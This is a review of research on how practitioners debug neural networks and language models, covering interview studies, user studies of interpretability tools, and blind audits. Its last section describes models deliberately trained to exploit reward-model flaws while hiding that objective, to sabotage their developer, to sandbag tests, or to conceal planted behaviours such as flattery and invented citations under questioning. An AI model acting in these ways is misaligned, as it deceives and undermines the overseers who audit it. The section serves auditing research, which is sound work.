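Five years later, Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, asked people how they test, debug and repair neural networks of any kind. Their sign-up survey drew 228 responses, of which 172 passed an attention check, but they had interviewed only four people by publication. All four were academic researchers, and only one mentioned industry experience. The study offers little evidence about companies, but its detail is useful.

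The interviewees often traced failures to badly formatted or inconsistent data. They checked by hand that arrays had the right dimensions at each stage, printed intermediate values and ran small tests. One had written scripts that recorded the details of every failure in a table. When this person's model did badly on names associated with a particular ethnicity, they found more data containing such names and retrained the model. This required no knowledge of how the network represented names. Another interviewee knew of dedicated debugging tools but preferred to ask ChatGPT for code and refine it with further prompts.

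People who build products on language models seem to work mainly on the prompt. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, held hour-long interviews with five practitioners, including data scientists, software engineers and product managers. Their products included banking chatbots, summaries of call-centre conversations and assistants that turn questions into database queries. When users found a failure, the team typically added a rule to the prompt and checked whether it worked. One interviewee had spent two months only adjusting prompts before the team settled for the accuracy it had reached. Some teams with more resources fine-tuned their models, but most preferred prompting because it was faster and cheaper.

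The interviewees usually judged a change by looking at a handful of outputs. One team had three developers spend an hour or two trying about 100 queries, and settled on the prompt if the results looked good. So few queries can easily miss a rare fault, or good answers that the change has made worse. The interviewees knew that formal measurement would be better, but it took too much labour to repeat after every edit. In one team, people could review outputs only about once a month.

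In systems with several agents, practitioners also have to find out which agent failed. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) reports on twelve practitioners at one multinational organisation who walked through examples from their own work. Seven were developers, two were research scientists, one was an engineering manager, and two were experts in other fields with little knowledge of AI. All twelve found the existing interfaces and logs hard to learn. One complained that agents carry on after a step has gone wrong, and another sometimes waited ten minutes for a whole workflow to finish just to check a fix. Their requests all concerned records outside the model: logs that show clearly which agent did what, a way to attribute a failure to one agent, and checks on each step's inputs and outputs.

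One research team was preparing to build a prompt editor with a growing test set, and the other a log viewer. Both had reason to ask about problems that such tools can solve, so it would be a mistake to conclude much from the fact that practitioners didn't mention activations.

### Who looks inside, and why others don't

No survey from 2026 appears to cover both how many practitioners use white-box tools on generative models and why the others don't. The closest is a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners in *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in explainability research. Thirty-four used methods that explain a finished model, a category that includes both black-box and white-box methods. The other nine used only models simple enough to interpret directly. Since every respondent used one approach or the other, the survey can't explain why people use neither.

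One likely reason is lack of access to model internals. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods need weights and activations, which restricts them to open-weight models, and that many of the most powerful models are proprietary.

Even people who build their own models rarely use explanation methods, so lack of access can't be the only reason practitioners don't use them. Beekman's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (2026), summarises earlier interviews with language data scientists at a software company. They generally knew about explanation methods but used them only occasionally, when a specific question came up. They had trouble telling when a method was appropriate, interpreting its output reliably and deciding what to do next.

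The interviews can't establish why practitioners don't ask for white-box tools, because they are a handful of self-reports from people who may never have had the option of using one. Prompts, logs and better data may solve most of their problems, or practitioners may not think to ask because few have ever had both a model whose internals they could inspect and a tool that worked on it. A better study would recruit teams running open-weight models, record which tools they tried on real faults, and ask about the ones they abandoned.

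### Symptoms, signs and failure patterns

Beekman proposes a framework for diagnosis, loosely borrowed from medicine. A symptom is a problem anyone can see in the output, such as an ignored instruction or a vague answer. A sign is evidence that takes a test or an instrument to obtain, such as an answer that changes when the question is reworded, or high attribution scores for irrelevant words. A failure pattern is a recurring combination of symptoms and signs that suggests an explanation, such as reliance on a superficial cue.

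The framework also separates what a model should know, which is the standard for the task, from what it really knows, which is what it turns out to rely on when someone varies the input or applies an attribution method. In the insurer's case, the symptom is the invented date of 14 March. The summariser should take dates only from the letter, so if attribution points to the blank line in the company's form, that is a sign. If the same happens across many letters, the engineer can propose a failure pattern in which the model follows the form's layout instead of the letter's content.

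Beekman treats a failure pattern as a hypothesis to test further and leaves repair out of the framework. The framework is mainly useful for making people write down what they expected, what they saw and what they inferred, which are easy to confuse.

Beekman built a toolkit with 13 diagnostic methods, three of which need access to the model's internals, and 17 performance metrics. Eight practitioners, recruited through the supervisors' professional contacts, each used it for about 30 minutes while thinking aloud. They were engineers, researchers, data scientists and doctoral students. Half examined a model that summarises scientific papers, and the other half examined one that simplifies them. They had no tutorial. There was also no known fault to find, so nobody could score a diagnosis as right or wrong.

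Seven of the eight participants ran the model to get a baseline before trying anything deeper, though one of them adjusted the prompt first. All eight compared several kinds of evidence before drawing a conclusion. One used SHAP and said it helped confirm that the model was not working well, as the outputs had already suggested. This confirmed only a symptom, though the participant then suspected that the model had a general weakness in handling meaning.

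The wording of the framework's "should know" and "really know" tests confused all eight participants, and one admitted they had "just clicked random stuff" when the toolkit asked for a selection. Six needed outside help with unfamiliar methods or metrics, and even when participants learned what a number measured, they did not know what to do about it. They still liked the toolkit, giving it an average score of 1.83 for attractiveness on a scale from −3 to 3, which counts as good. Its score for clarity was 0.97, below the average for such products.

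No participant completed a full round of guessing a cause, changing something and comparing the results. Beekman blames missing functions, the short sessions and the limits of a prototype, and concludes that support for the whole investigation matters more than additional methods. That may be right, but half an hour with an unfamiliar tool is a hard test for any method that takes time to learn. Beekman both designed the toolkit and analysed the interviews, and acknowledges that this risks bias.

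### What people need from a tool or an AI assistant

The studies cover different models and jobs, but their participants ask for many of the same things. One is help stating what they expect of a model. One team Hong and colleagues interviewed turned users' expectations into rules for the model, such as that better grades should never lower an applicant's score. When such a rule badly hurt accuracy, the team lacked good tools for finding out why. The expectation itself could be mistaken, and another interviewee called clients' false beliefs about their own data "superstitions". Writing an expectation down at least lets someone find out whether it or the model is wrong. Doing this first matters even more when working from a list of active features, because a person who starts with the list can usually find something in it that seems to explain the failure.

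Debugging records have to be detailed enough to use later. All eight of Beekman's participants valued the toolkit's tags, notes and histories. They expected to tag a single bad output, but the toolkit only let them tag a whole run. Lee and Kahng's interviewees often kept their test cases in just a list in a shared document.

People also need to see many failures together, which is why they make their own failure tables. Tools that display one prompt at a time make this difficult. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where thirteen philosophy graduate students, none with a background in machine-learning research, used the logit lens on an open-weight model. Of the ten who completed the exercise, nine found signs of something interesting in their own prompts. But one of them could not see how to draw firm conclusions about the model's general behaviour, and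 another produced more graphs than anyone could read. The students were not practitioners, but an engineer with 100 faulty summaries and a tool that shows one activation at a time would face the same difficulty.

A tool must fit into work already under way. Hong and colleagues heard that software from academic research was often unreliable, hard to connect to a company's systems or too slow for its data. One of the twelve practitioners in the *XAGEN* interviews estimated that installing and learning an agent tool would take someone a week. A participant in the Delft study wanted to change the prompt and rerun just the sample that had gone badly, but the toolkit could only rerun everything. Combining every function in one product may not solve these problems. One of Zohra and Johnson's interviewees argued that a tool that does more has to make more assumptions, and that one of those assumptions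 will soon fail.

Practitioners also need tools to show them something they can act on. A data scientist in healthcare told Hong and colleagues that a list of the ten most influential variables did not help doctors at all, because they wanted to know about things they could change. The user-experience researcher in the same study wanted "the ability to perturb it, to ask it questions". After using the logit lens, several of the philosophy students asked, unprompted, for a way to test whether the model used what the lens had revealed, so Lincroft and colleagues added activation patching to their tool. This is probably the most important request in these studies for debugging, because most displays show only that information is present in the model, not whether the model uses it.

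An AI assistant could supply some of the missing advice. One of Zohra and Johnson's interviewees wanted a tool that would notice a rising test error and suggest a lower learning rate or more data. A participant in the Delft study would have pasted the metrics into a language model and asked what they meant. But the *XAGEN* interviewees said invented and incorrect output was a recurring problem with the models they already used, and an assistant built on such a model can give a wrong diagnosis that reads as fluently as a correct one. Its suggestions would be safer if each came with a test the person could run. Zohra and Johnson's interviewees were content to automate routine checks but thought unexpected failures would still need human judgement.

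Finally, even practitioners who consider themselves experts need to keep learning. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) reports interviews with 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods, starting with how to formulate the problem. Seven practitioners then tried early designs for learning aids. The researchers concluded that self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular help during their work, regardless of experience. Ordinary training doesn't seem to be enough. One of Zohra and Johnson's interviewees complained that tutorials teach people to build models but never explain what might go wrong. Participants overlooked the guidance in Beekman's toolkit or found it insufficient. Beekman recommends putting guidance at the point where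 a person has to decide what to do with a result.

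## Studies of people using the tools

Nine user studies published between 2022 and 2026 had people try tools for understanding or debugging AI models. Only two compared people working with and without a tool and scored whether they found the right answer. In both, people did better with the tool. One of these tools compares sets of outputs and the other checks whether the parts of an image-generation workflow fit together, so neither shows a model's internals. A third study compared a debugging tool for AI agents with a reduced version of the same tool, and people described the errors equally well with either. Two studies measured only what participants thought of the tool. The other four measured what participants did or knew, such as how many faults they found, but had no group working without a tool. None of the nine followed practitioners to see whether a tool changed their decisions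 about a real product.

### Correcting an image-text model

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners a view of CLIP's internals and watched them debug it. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, and can classify a picture by comparing its scores for several labels. The results are only a loose guide to debugging a chatbot, because CLIP is not a generative model and each answer in the study was a single label that a person could check at a glance.

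The participants used a web tool that lists the SAE features active for a picture, ranked by attribution. Each feature comes with a short description and example images that activate it strongly. A slider m, running from −1 to 1, changes a feature's activation a to a(1 + m), so −1 switches the feature off and 1 doubles it. The user then reruns the classification to see what changed.

Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers took part, and seven had never used steering. They thought aloud during sessions of about 40 minutes. In the first task, writing on a picture overrode what the picture showed, so the model identified a banana as a zebra. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted the prediction towards a lower-status job. The tool displayed the correct label for every picture. Participants began with the attributions alone, and the experimenters enabled the sliders once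 a participant started to form a theory or stopped making progress.

| Outcome | Writing on the picture | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the fault | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Identified the feature responsible | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Corrected the prediction | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average number of attempts | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Without the sliders, all eight participants reasoned by association, connecting the features at the top of the list with the wrong answer. With the sliders, all eight moved from inspecting features to testing them by intervention. Six stated a hypothesis before their first change, while the other two changed features and watched what happened. Seven tested features they suspected by switching them off, and only two tried boosting features for the right answer. The tool may have encouraged switching features off, since it puts those that contributed most to the wrong prediction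 at the top.

Testing a suspected cause is better than guessing from a list. But participants couldn't run steering tests until they had the sliders, so some of the shift in their reasoning was inevitable. They also all got the sliders second, after practising on the same pictures, so Labarta and colleagues don't attribute the change to steering alone.

The researchers call the 100% fix rate a ceiling effect, because when everyone succeeds, the result can't show whether one tool works better than another. Both faults were easy to see in the picture, and one participant asked for a problem they could not have worked out without help.

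Another participant corrected the prediction for the banana picture on the fourth attempt by moving sliders and watching the result, but never noticed that the writing was the problem or identified the feature that responded to it. Labarta and colleagues take this as a sign that steering supports exploration. It also shows that a user can fix an error without diagnosing it. Because the correct label was on screen, a participant could keep adjusting until the prediction matched it. Someone else got to "banana" by boosting features related to bananas, which could work whatever had caused the mistake.

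An engineer can't predict from either fix how the model will handle the next picture. The study didn't measure a break rate, although the participants raised the issue themselves. Three worried that changing one feature would disturb others, and three pointed out that correcting one picture proves little about the rest. One suggested showing a global score beside each local fix, so that users could judge whether the fix was worth the damage elsewhere.

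Only one participant understood how the slider worked. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and one thought it was a kind of fine-tuning. Someone with either belief could easily conclude that they had repaired the model, when they had only changed its response to a single picture.

### Exploring and checking a language model's features

Labarta and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that measured how steering affects users. In one, 190 people rated the emotion in steered text, which tested whether they noticed the steering, not whether it helped them do anything. The other is in *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system that takes a concept the user types in, finds SAE features of a small Gemma 2 model that seem to match it, and lets the user test those features on new text and steer with them.

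Twelve computer science students with some experience of language-model research tried the system. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their own. They then answered ten questions about the system on a five-point scale, and the average answers ranged from 4.33 to 4.67. Li and colleagues report these ratings and the students' comments, but neither can show whether the students chose suitable features. The students also had no other tool to compare the system with, so their ratings are hard to interpret.

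One of the system's worked examples is more informative than the ratings. An expert looked up a feature whose automatic label mentioned plants, but the feature also responded strongly to a passage where "plant" meant a factory. It seemed to detect the word as much as the idea, which the expert discovered only by reading the passages behind the label. Labarta and colleagues' participants also preferred raw evidence. Seven of the eight valued the example images, while four found the written descriptions confusing.

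Someone therefore has to check the labels, and a typical SAE has too many for anyone to read. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three interpretability researchers to check the labels of 16,384 features from one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each feature, three language models had written an explanation, and automatic tests had scored it. The researchers read passages that activated a feature and decided whether the explanations were good. If not, they chose among three reasons: the explanations had missed a surface pattern such as a word ending, they had missed a shared context such as a topic, or the passages had nothing in common.

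They also looked for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's explanation was accurate, and an expert could see the problem only by reading the two side by side.

In about two hours, each expert gave between 85 and 106 features a final category by hand. A classifier then used those decisions to categorise the rest, and estimated that 45% to 51% of all the features were well explained. To test the results, one of the researchers built an answer key for 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues scored the experts against this key with macro-F1 (maximum 1), which penalises both misses and false alarms within each category and then averages over the categories.

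| Labels compared with the answer key | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Simple rule using only automatic scores | 0.36 |
| One expert's session, including the classifier's labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert's labels by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| The classifier's labels | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The experts' judgements were much more useful than the classifier's attempt to extend them to more features. The combined score of 0.62 doesn't change this, because at least one expert had labelled every feature in the answer key by hand, so the score is little guide to performance on the other 16,000. The key probably contains more difficult features than usual, since the system sends borderline cases to the experts, and this may make the classifier look worse than it is.

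Automatic scores were worst at recognising features that respond to unrelated passages. The simple rule identified only 10% of these features and classed 58% as well explained, whereas the experts' sessions identified 67% to 87%. The rule was better than the experts at recognising good explanations, identifying 84% compared with their 55% to 75%. An engineer who sees a high score beside a label should therefore still read some passages. One expert also wanted to type in new text to see whether a feature would respond.

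These experts were debugging the interpretability tool. They had no faulty output to explain, so the study can't show how much improved labels would help someone trying to explain one.

Lincroft and colleagues' workshop for philosophy students led them to build PatchLens, a white-box tool that runs the logit lens and activation patching in a browser. They tested it in a randomised study of 61 people, recruited online, who had no formal background in AI. Thirty-two used PatchLens on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, and the other 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to how the parts of a small language model work. Participants worked through a tutorial and then took a 13-question test on how language models produce text, but they did not do any debugging.

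The PatchLens group answered 7.4 questions correctly on average, and the other group answered 8.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more, so the result is inconclusive, but any advantage from PatchLens is probably small.

People's behavior differed much more between the two tools. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Some of this difference comes from how the tools open, since Transformer Explainer starts with a sentence already in place and PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt. Trying one's own inputs is a good habit for debugging, but here it didn't come with a better understanding of the model.

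### Comparing sets of outputs

Engineers who change a prompt or switch models need to know what else has changed, but random variation between runs makes this hard to see. Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, developed a method that uses only the outputs, collecting many from each version and searching for groups of tokens that occur systematically more often in one set. In a demonstration, a Llama model wrote short stories about a doctor. With no name in the prompt, 73% of the doctors were women, but when the prompt called the doctor Smith, 99% were men. The method revealed this change by listing "He" and "he" as a pattern.

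The researchers then gave 50 crowdworkers two pairs of text groups to compare, and later excluded three who failed quality checks. Each group held ten texts of at most 30 words. The groups in one pair differed in the doctor's gender, while those in the other, about harvests in Kansas and Kenya, differed in the crops. The researchers randomised when participants saw a token pattern meant to help them.

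Without seeing a pattern, fewer than 60% of participants spotted the gender difference and only 25% spotted the crops. With one, more people found each difference, and the improvement was greater for the crops. However, participants saw the pattern for the difference they were supposed to find. An engineer using the method would get a list of patterns and have to decide which ones mattered, so the benefit in practice could be considerably smaller.

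Without help, people comparing ten outputs with ten others missed a real change and saw changes that weren't there. In the farming texts, 54% of participants reported differences other than the crops, although no other systematic difference existed. The teams that Lee and Kahng interviewed often judged a new prompt in a similar way, by looking over a handful of outputs. Hedderich and colleagues kept their texts short because participants in a pilot study risked being overwhelmed, and expect longer texts to make the task even harder.

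### Finding and fixing errors in agents

Practitioners debugging agents have to read long logs. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied a team of five agents that failed on questions requiring web research. One question was how many times a particular baseball player had been at bat in 1977. The agents exchanged 71 messages before giving a wrong answer. The web-browsing agent misread a table of statistics, and the team kept returning to a more famous player, among other errors.

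AGDebugger lets a developer reset the conversation to any earlier message, edit it and run the agents again from that point. It also draws a map of the conversation and its edited versions. Six people at Microsoft, all with experience of language models, had 15 minutes to examine each of two failed runs. They used the full tool on one run and a version without resets or the map on the other. They described the errors equally well with both versions, but five of the six preferred the full tool.

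If the study had recorded only preferences, the tool would have looked successful. But six participants are too few to rule out a modest difference in diagnosis, and they spent about ten of the 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit. With more time, being able to test a guess might have improved their descriptions.

In the second part, eight new participants received a list of the errors that the first group had found. Even with this list and the full tool, only two of them got the agents to the correct answer within 30 minutes. Of the 24 edits the participants made, 14 added more specific instructions, such as telling the browsing agent to sort the table before reading the first row. The rest simplified an instruction or changed the plan. Both successful participants had edited messages near the beginning of the conversation. Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits may have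 little effect because the agents are still responding to all the earlier messages.

Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because the agents can behave differently from run to run even without an edit. The researchers recommend repeating the same edit several times to check. None of the eight participants changed the agents' standing instructions or settings, apparently for fear of breaking something, so even a successful edit fixed only one conversation.

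Wang and colleagues interviewed twelve practitioners, built the log viewer XAGEN, and then tested it with eight people at their organisation. The participants tried to improve two agent workflows that the researchers had set up to produce poor results. One workflow designed a web page and the other wrote part of an academic paper. Each participant used XAGEN for one workflow and raw logs with a commercial viewer for the other, with the order balanced across participants. They rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. The researchers left objective measures, such as the time needed to find an error and the accuracy of corrections, for later work.

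### Checking the wiring of image generators

The largest measured improvement comes from a tool that does not use model activations. In *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong*, Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied faults in ComfyUI, a program where people build image generators by connecting models and processing steps in a diagram. ComfyUI checks only that connected parts handle the same broad kind of data, so it will accept, for example, a decoder made for a different family of models and produce an image with corrupted colours. Their tool compares more detailed requirements, such as model family and image dimensions, before anything runs. It names the conflicting parts and, where possible, the file or setting to change.

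Ten people with at least three months' experience of such workflows took part. Each examined twelve workflows, six with the checker's report and six without. The researchers varied which workflows came with a report, so that five people saw each workflow with one and the other five saw it without. Six of the workflows had faults that produced a bad image without any error message, two crashed and four were sound. Participants always saw the diagram, a description of what the workflow should do, details of the model files, and the resulting image or error message.

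| Outcome | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Located a fault that gave no error message | 11 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Located a fault that caused a crash | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose a valid repair, both kinds of fault | 12 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| Recognised a sound workflow | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

No participant did worse with the report on any measure. This is good evidence that the tool helped, since the same people faced similar faults with and without it and the researchers knew the right answers. With the report, participants located 35 faults but chose a valid repair for only 25 of them. They picked repairs from a menu and did not have to carry them out, so real repairs would probably succeed less often.

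A report can help only when the checker detects the fault. Ma and colleagues rebuilt 108 failures that users had reported, and the checker detected 72 of them. It detected only 8 of the 20 that gave no error message. It also can't find a fault inside a single model, such as one that makes an image generator always draw an extra finger, because the connections in such a workflow are all correct.

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the type of information in the report. A statement that two named parts are incompatible is close to a diagnosis and often suggests the repair, whereas a user given a list of active features must work out both the diagnosis and the repair. The study's design would still suit a white-box tool just as well. Researchers could give practitioners a mixture of faulty and sound outputs from a language model, supply feature displays for half of them, and score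 diagnosis and repair separately.

### When people trust an explanation too much

Researchers studying image classifiers noticed early on that people read too much into explanations of them. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) asked 18 practitioners to examine a model that identified ten bird species. The researchers had planted faults in the model by choosing which images to train it on. For example, every training image of one woodpecker contained a cactus, so the model learned to look for the cactus. The practitioners had saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer, and written summaries of what the model relied on across many images.

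In an hour, participants found an average of 3.5 faults for which they could also propose a sensible correction. This number doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because there was no comparison group working without them and the researchers directed everyone's attention to four particular failures towards the end. Participants who had rarely built such models often didn't know where to start, while three of the most experienced found fewer than two faults because they didn't think of debugging as a matter of looking at features.

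The explanations seem to have encouraged people to check their theories, a step that most practitioners interviewed earlier in the project had skipped. But the checks were often weak. Some participants formed a theory from very few images and never tested it. One decided that the model depended too much on colour, took images of several other species as confirmation, and didn't ask which colours or species were affected. Others assumed that the highlighted features were sound whenever the model's answer was right. Participants also tended to ignore classes with high accuracy unless prompted, although a model that recognises woodpeckers by the cacti around them will score well if the test images contain cacti too.

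Lincroft and colleagues cite other research with similar results. Machine-learning practitioners who used explanation tools in their own work trusted the output too much and applied it beyond what the methods support. Ordinary users thought highlighted regions had caused an answer when the model did not rely on them. Explanations of language models' answers helped people trust the model appropriately in some studies and inflated their trust in others.

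Later studies have tried several remedies. Labarta and colleagues gave eight participants sliders for testing an explanation. Before they had the sliders, two participants expressed strong trust because the explanations seemed plausible and coherent. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes, which is a better reason for trust, and five mentioned limits to their conclusions without being asked. However, the researchers did not deliberately include a misleading explanation, and every participant's changes eventually produced the right label, so the study doesn't show whether participants would have rejected a wrong explanation.

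The order in which people see evidence may matter too. One of Kim and colleagues' three experts read the machine-written explanations before the passages. After reading the explanations for one feature, this expert expected passages about something "missing", found few that seemed to fit and judged the explanations inadequate. The expert then looked more closely, found phrases such as "citation omitted" and reversed the decision. The same expert also reversed decisions on two other features. The two experts who read the passages first didn't reverse any. Three people are too few to establish a rule, but reading the passages before the explanation takes an engineer almost no extra effort.

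Warnings about a technique's limits may do little on their own to reduce overconfidence. Lincroft and colleagues placed an explanation of each technique's limits right beside its results. PatchLens users still rated their own understanding at 3.45 out of 5, compared with 3.30 in the other group, and answered 57% of the questions correctly, compared with 67%. Both differences could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that the warnings made people more modest.

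In XAGEN, a language model judges each agent's output and gives its reasons. Some participants copied those reasons into their revised prompts, and one found the model's feedback sometimes "even more thorough than my own". Wang and colleagues had not yet measured how often the model's judgments were right, so it is unclear whether copying its reasons was sensible.

Ma and colleagues included sound workflows to check for one kind of over-trust, and the reports did not lead people to see faults in those workflows. A more demanding test would be to give people some plausible but wrong reports and count how many they accept. Researchers would need to know the true cause of each fault to do this, as they do in blind audits where human teams search for a fault that others have planted.

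## Audits of models with deliberately planted faults

In a blind audit, researchers train a fault into a model and hand the model to investigators who don't know what the fault is. For example, they could train a model that summarises claims for an insurer to play down the injuries of claimants over 70, then ask an engineer whether anything is wrong with it. Because the researchers know the fault, they can check the engineer's answer and measure how much different tools help on the same model.

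Auditing differs slightly from debugging. Engineers usually start with a complaint, such as one about an invented date, and look for its cause, whereas an auditor has no complaint to start from and must first notice something odd. In some audits, the auditor must then find the cause of the odd behaviour, while in others a description is enough. No one had to repair the model in any of the audits discussed here, so they are evidence only about noticing and diagnosing faults.

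### Four teams and one hidden objective

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a blind audit with human teams. The audited model exploited flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the audited model, it first learned about the flaws from invented documents describing a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, including a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the audited model to act on 47 of these biases without disclosing why.

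The resulting habits were easy to see. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the model put chocolate into every recipe, asked for tips and broke coding conventions. To win, a team had to find the single objective behind all of them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams did so.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, attribute the teams' success to inspecting active SAE features, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task crucially relied on access to the training data. Both could be right, since a team could use a feature related to reward models to decide what to search for, then find the answer in the documents about the fictional study. But three wins in four aren't enough to determine how much each source of evidence contributed. This matters because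 few practitioners outside the lab that developed a model have its training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

A good audit also includes some models without faults, to see whether investigators raise false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes such an audit at Anthropic. One person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and the audit tested Anthropic's methods as a whole, so the result can't be credited to any particular tool.

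### Replaying the game with agents

People can't play the same auditing game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Expert auditors are also scarce and differ in skill. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore describes an investigator agent, an AI system that is given tools and told to find out what is wrong with another model. Researchers can make as many fresh runs of the agent as they like with each tool and compare the average results.

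Anthropic's agent won 13% of the time on the target from the human game, and it tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. The gain came from organising more attempts rather than from a better view of the model's internals.

Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to winning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a further result that casts doubt on how much this success depended on the target's internals. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text that lacked those documents. The successful SAE may therefore have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating training data. An auditor without that data could not have built it.

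The agents are also an imperfect substitute for people. Anthropic notes that they sometimes lose track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't, and that the researchers developed and tested the agents on the same game.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether a white-box tool could succeed without the training data. They trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in a few snippets of text. They trained both on general text that contained none of the invented documents. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the published game. They gave it different combinations of the autoencoder, the SAE, conversation with the target and search of the training data.

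Agents with the autoencoder found the root cause even without access to the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one containing chocolate, and ran the autoencoder on the whole response. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions identified the chocolate as an example of known biases in reward models, most often at the token that marks the start of the model's turn. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), by contrast, did not reliably help in any combination. They supplied features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits.

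This is good evidence that a white-box tool can help find a cause, though the researchers' prior knowledge made the test easier. They placed the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an autoencoder trained at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model often named specific habits but never mentioned reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar fault would have had to guess the layer or train several autoencoders. The autoencoder also started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained what the target had learned from the invented documents. Anyone with the target's weights could do the same, but it means the autoencoder started with more information about the target's training data than its own training text suggests.

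The researchers also changed the marking scheme. They thought the earlier one gave too little credit to reports that used the model's internals to establish the cause, so they added a clause crediting that evidence. They calibrated the automated grader against 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand. The change seems reasonable, but with both a new marking scheme and a new auditor, the results can't be compared directly with the earlier win rates.

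The autoencoder's value also depended on which training data the agent could search. Agents that could search all of it won more often if they also had the autoencoder. When agents had only the early training text, which included the invented documents, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. They did better than agents with all the data, which expected the fault to come from later training and mostly looked there. A hint about where to search might have helped those agents as much as the autoencoder did.

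The autoencoder mainly helped agents trace odd habits they had already seen to their causes, which is where an engineer with a known symptom most needs help. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

### Fifty-six targets and thirteen sets of tools

Testing a tool on a single planted fault can't establish how it performs on others. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations on AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

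Each behaviour has four model versions. Two learned it from demonstrations (conversations in which an assistant behaves that way), and two learned it from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model was trained more strongly than the other not to disclose the behaviour when questioned.

The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target model, and in twelve of the thirteen set-ups it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a judge model rated any of the ten guesses correct. The study included 16 runs for each combination of target model and set-up, or 11,648 in total.

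Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an engineer whose tool yields one correct suspicion and nine false ones still has a lot of testing to do. Every target model also had a planted fault, so the agent never had to conclude that a model was sound.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Second-best black-box tool | 53.2% |
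| Third-best black-box tool | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a second language model to write varied prompts, run them on the target model and return the results. When the investigator had to devise its own prompts for the same methods, it did no better than with chat alone. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from automating the testing of many inputs.

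The effect of white-box tools depended heavily on the target. On the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the agent succeeded in 40.2% of runs with chat alone and an average of 46.9% across the five white-box tools. On models that had learned from demonstrations, with the same concealment training, the average was within a percentage point of chat alone. With the stronger concealment training, white-box tools reduced success by an average of 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on demonstration-trained ones. The demonstration-trained models with stronger concealment were the hardest group. Nine of the twelve tools of all kinds made the agent less successful on them, and the best added only 2.1 points.

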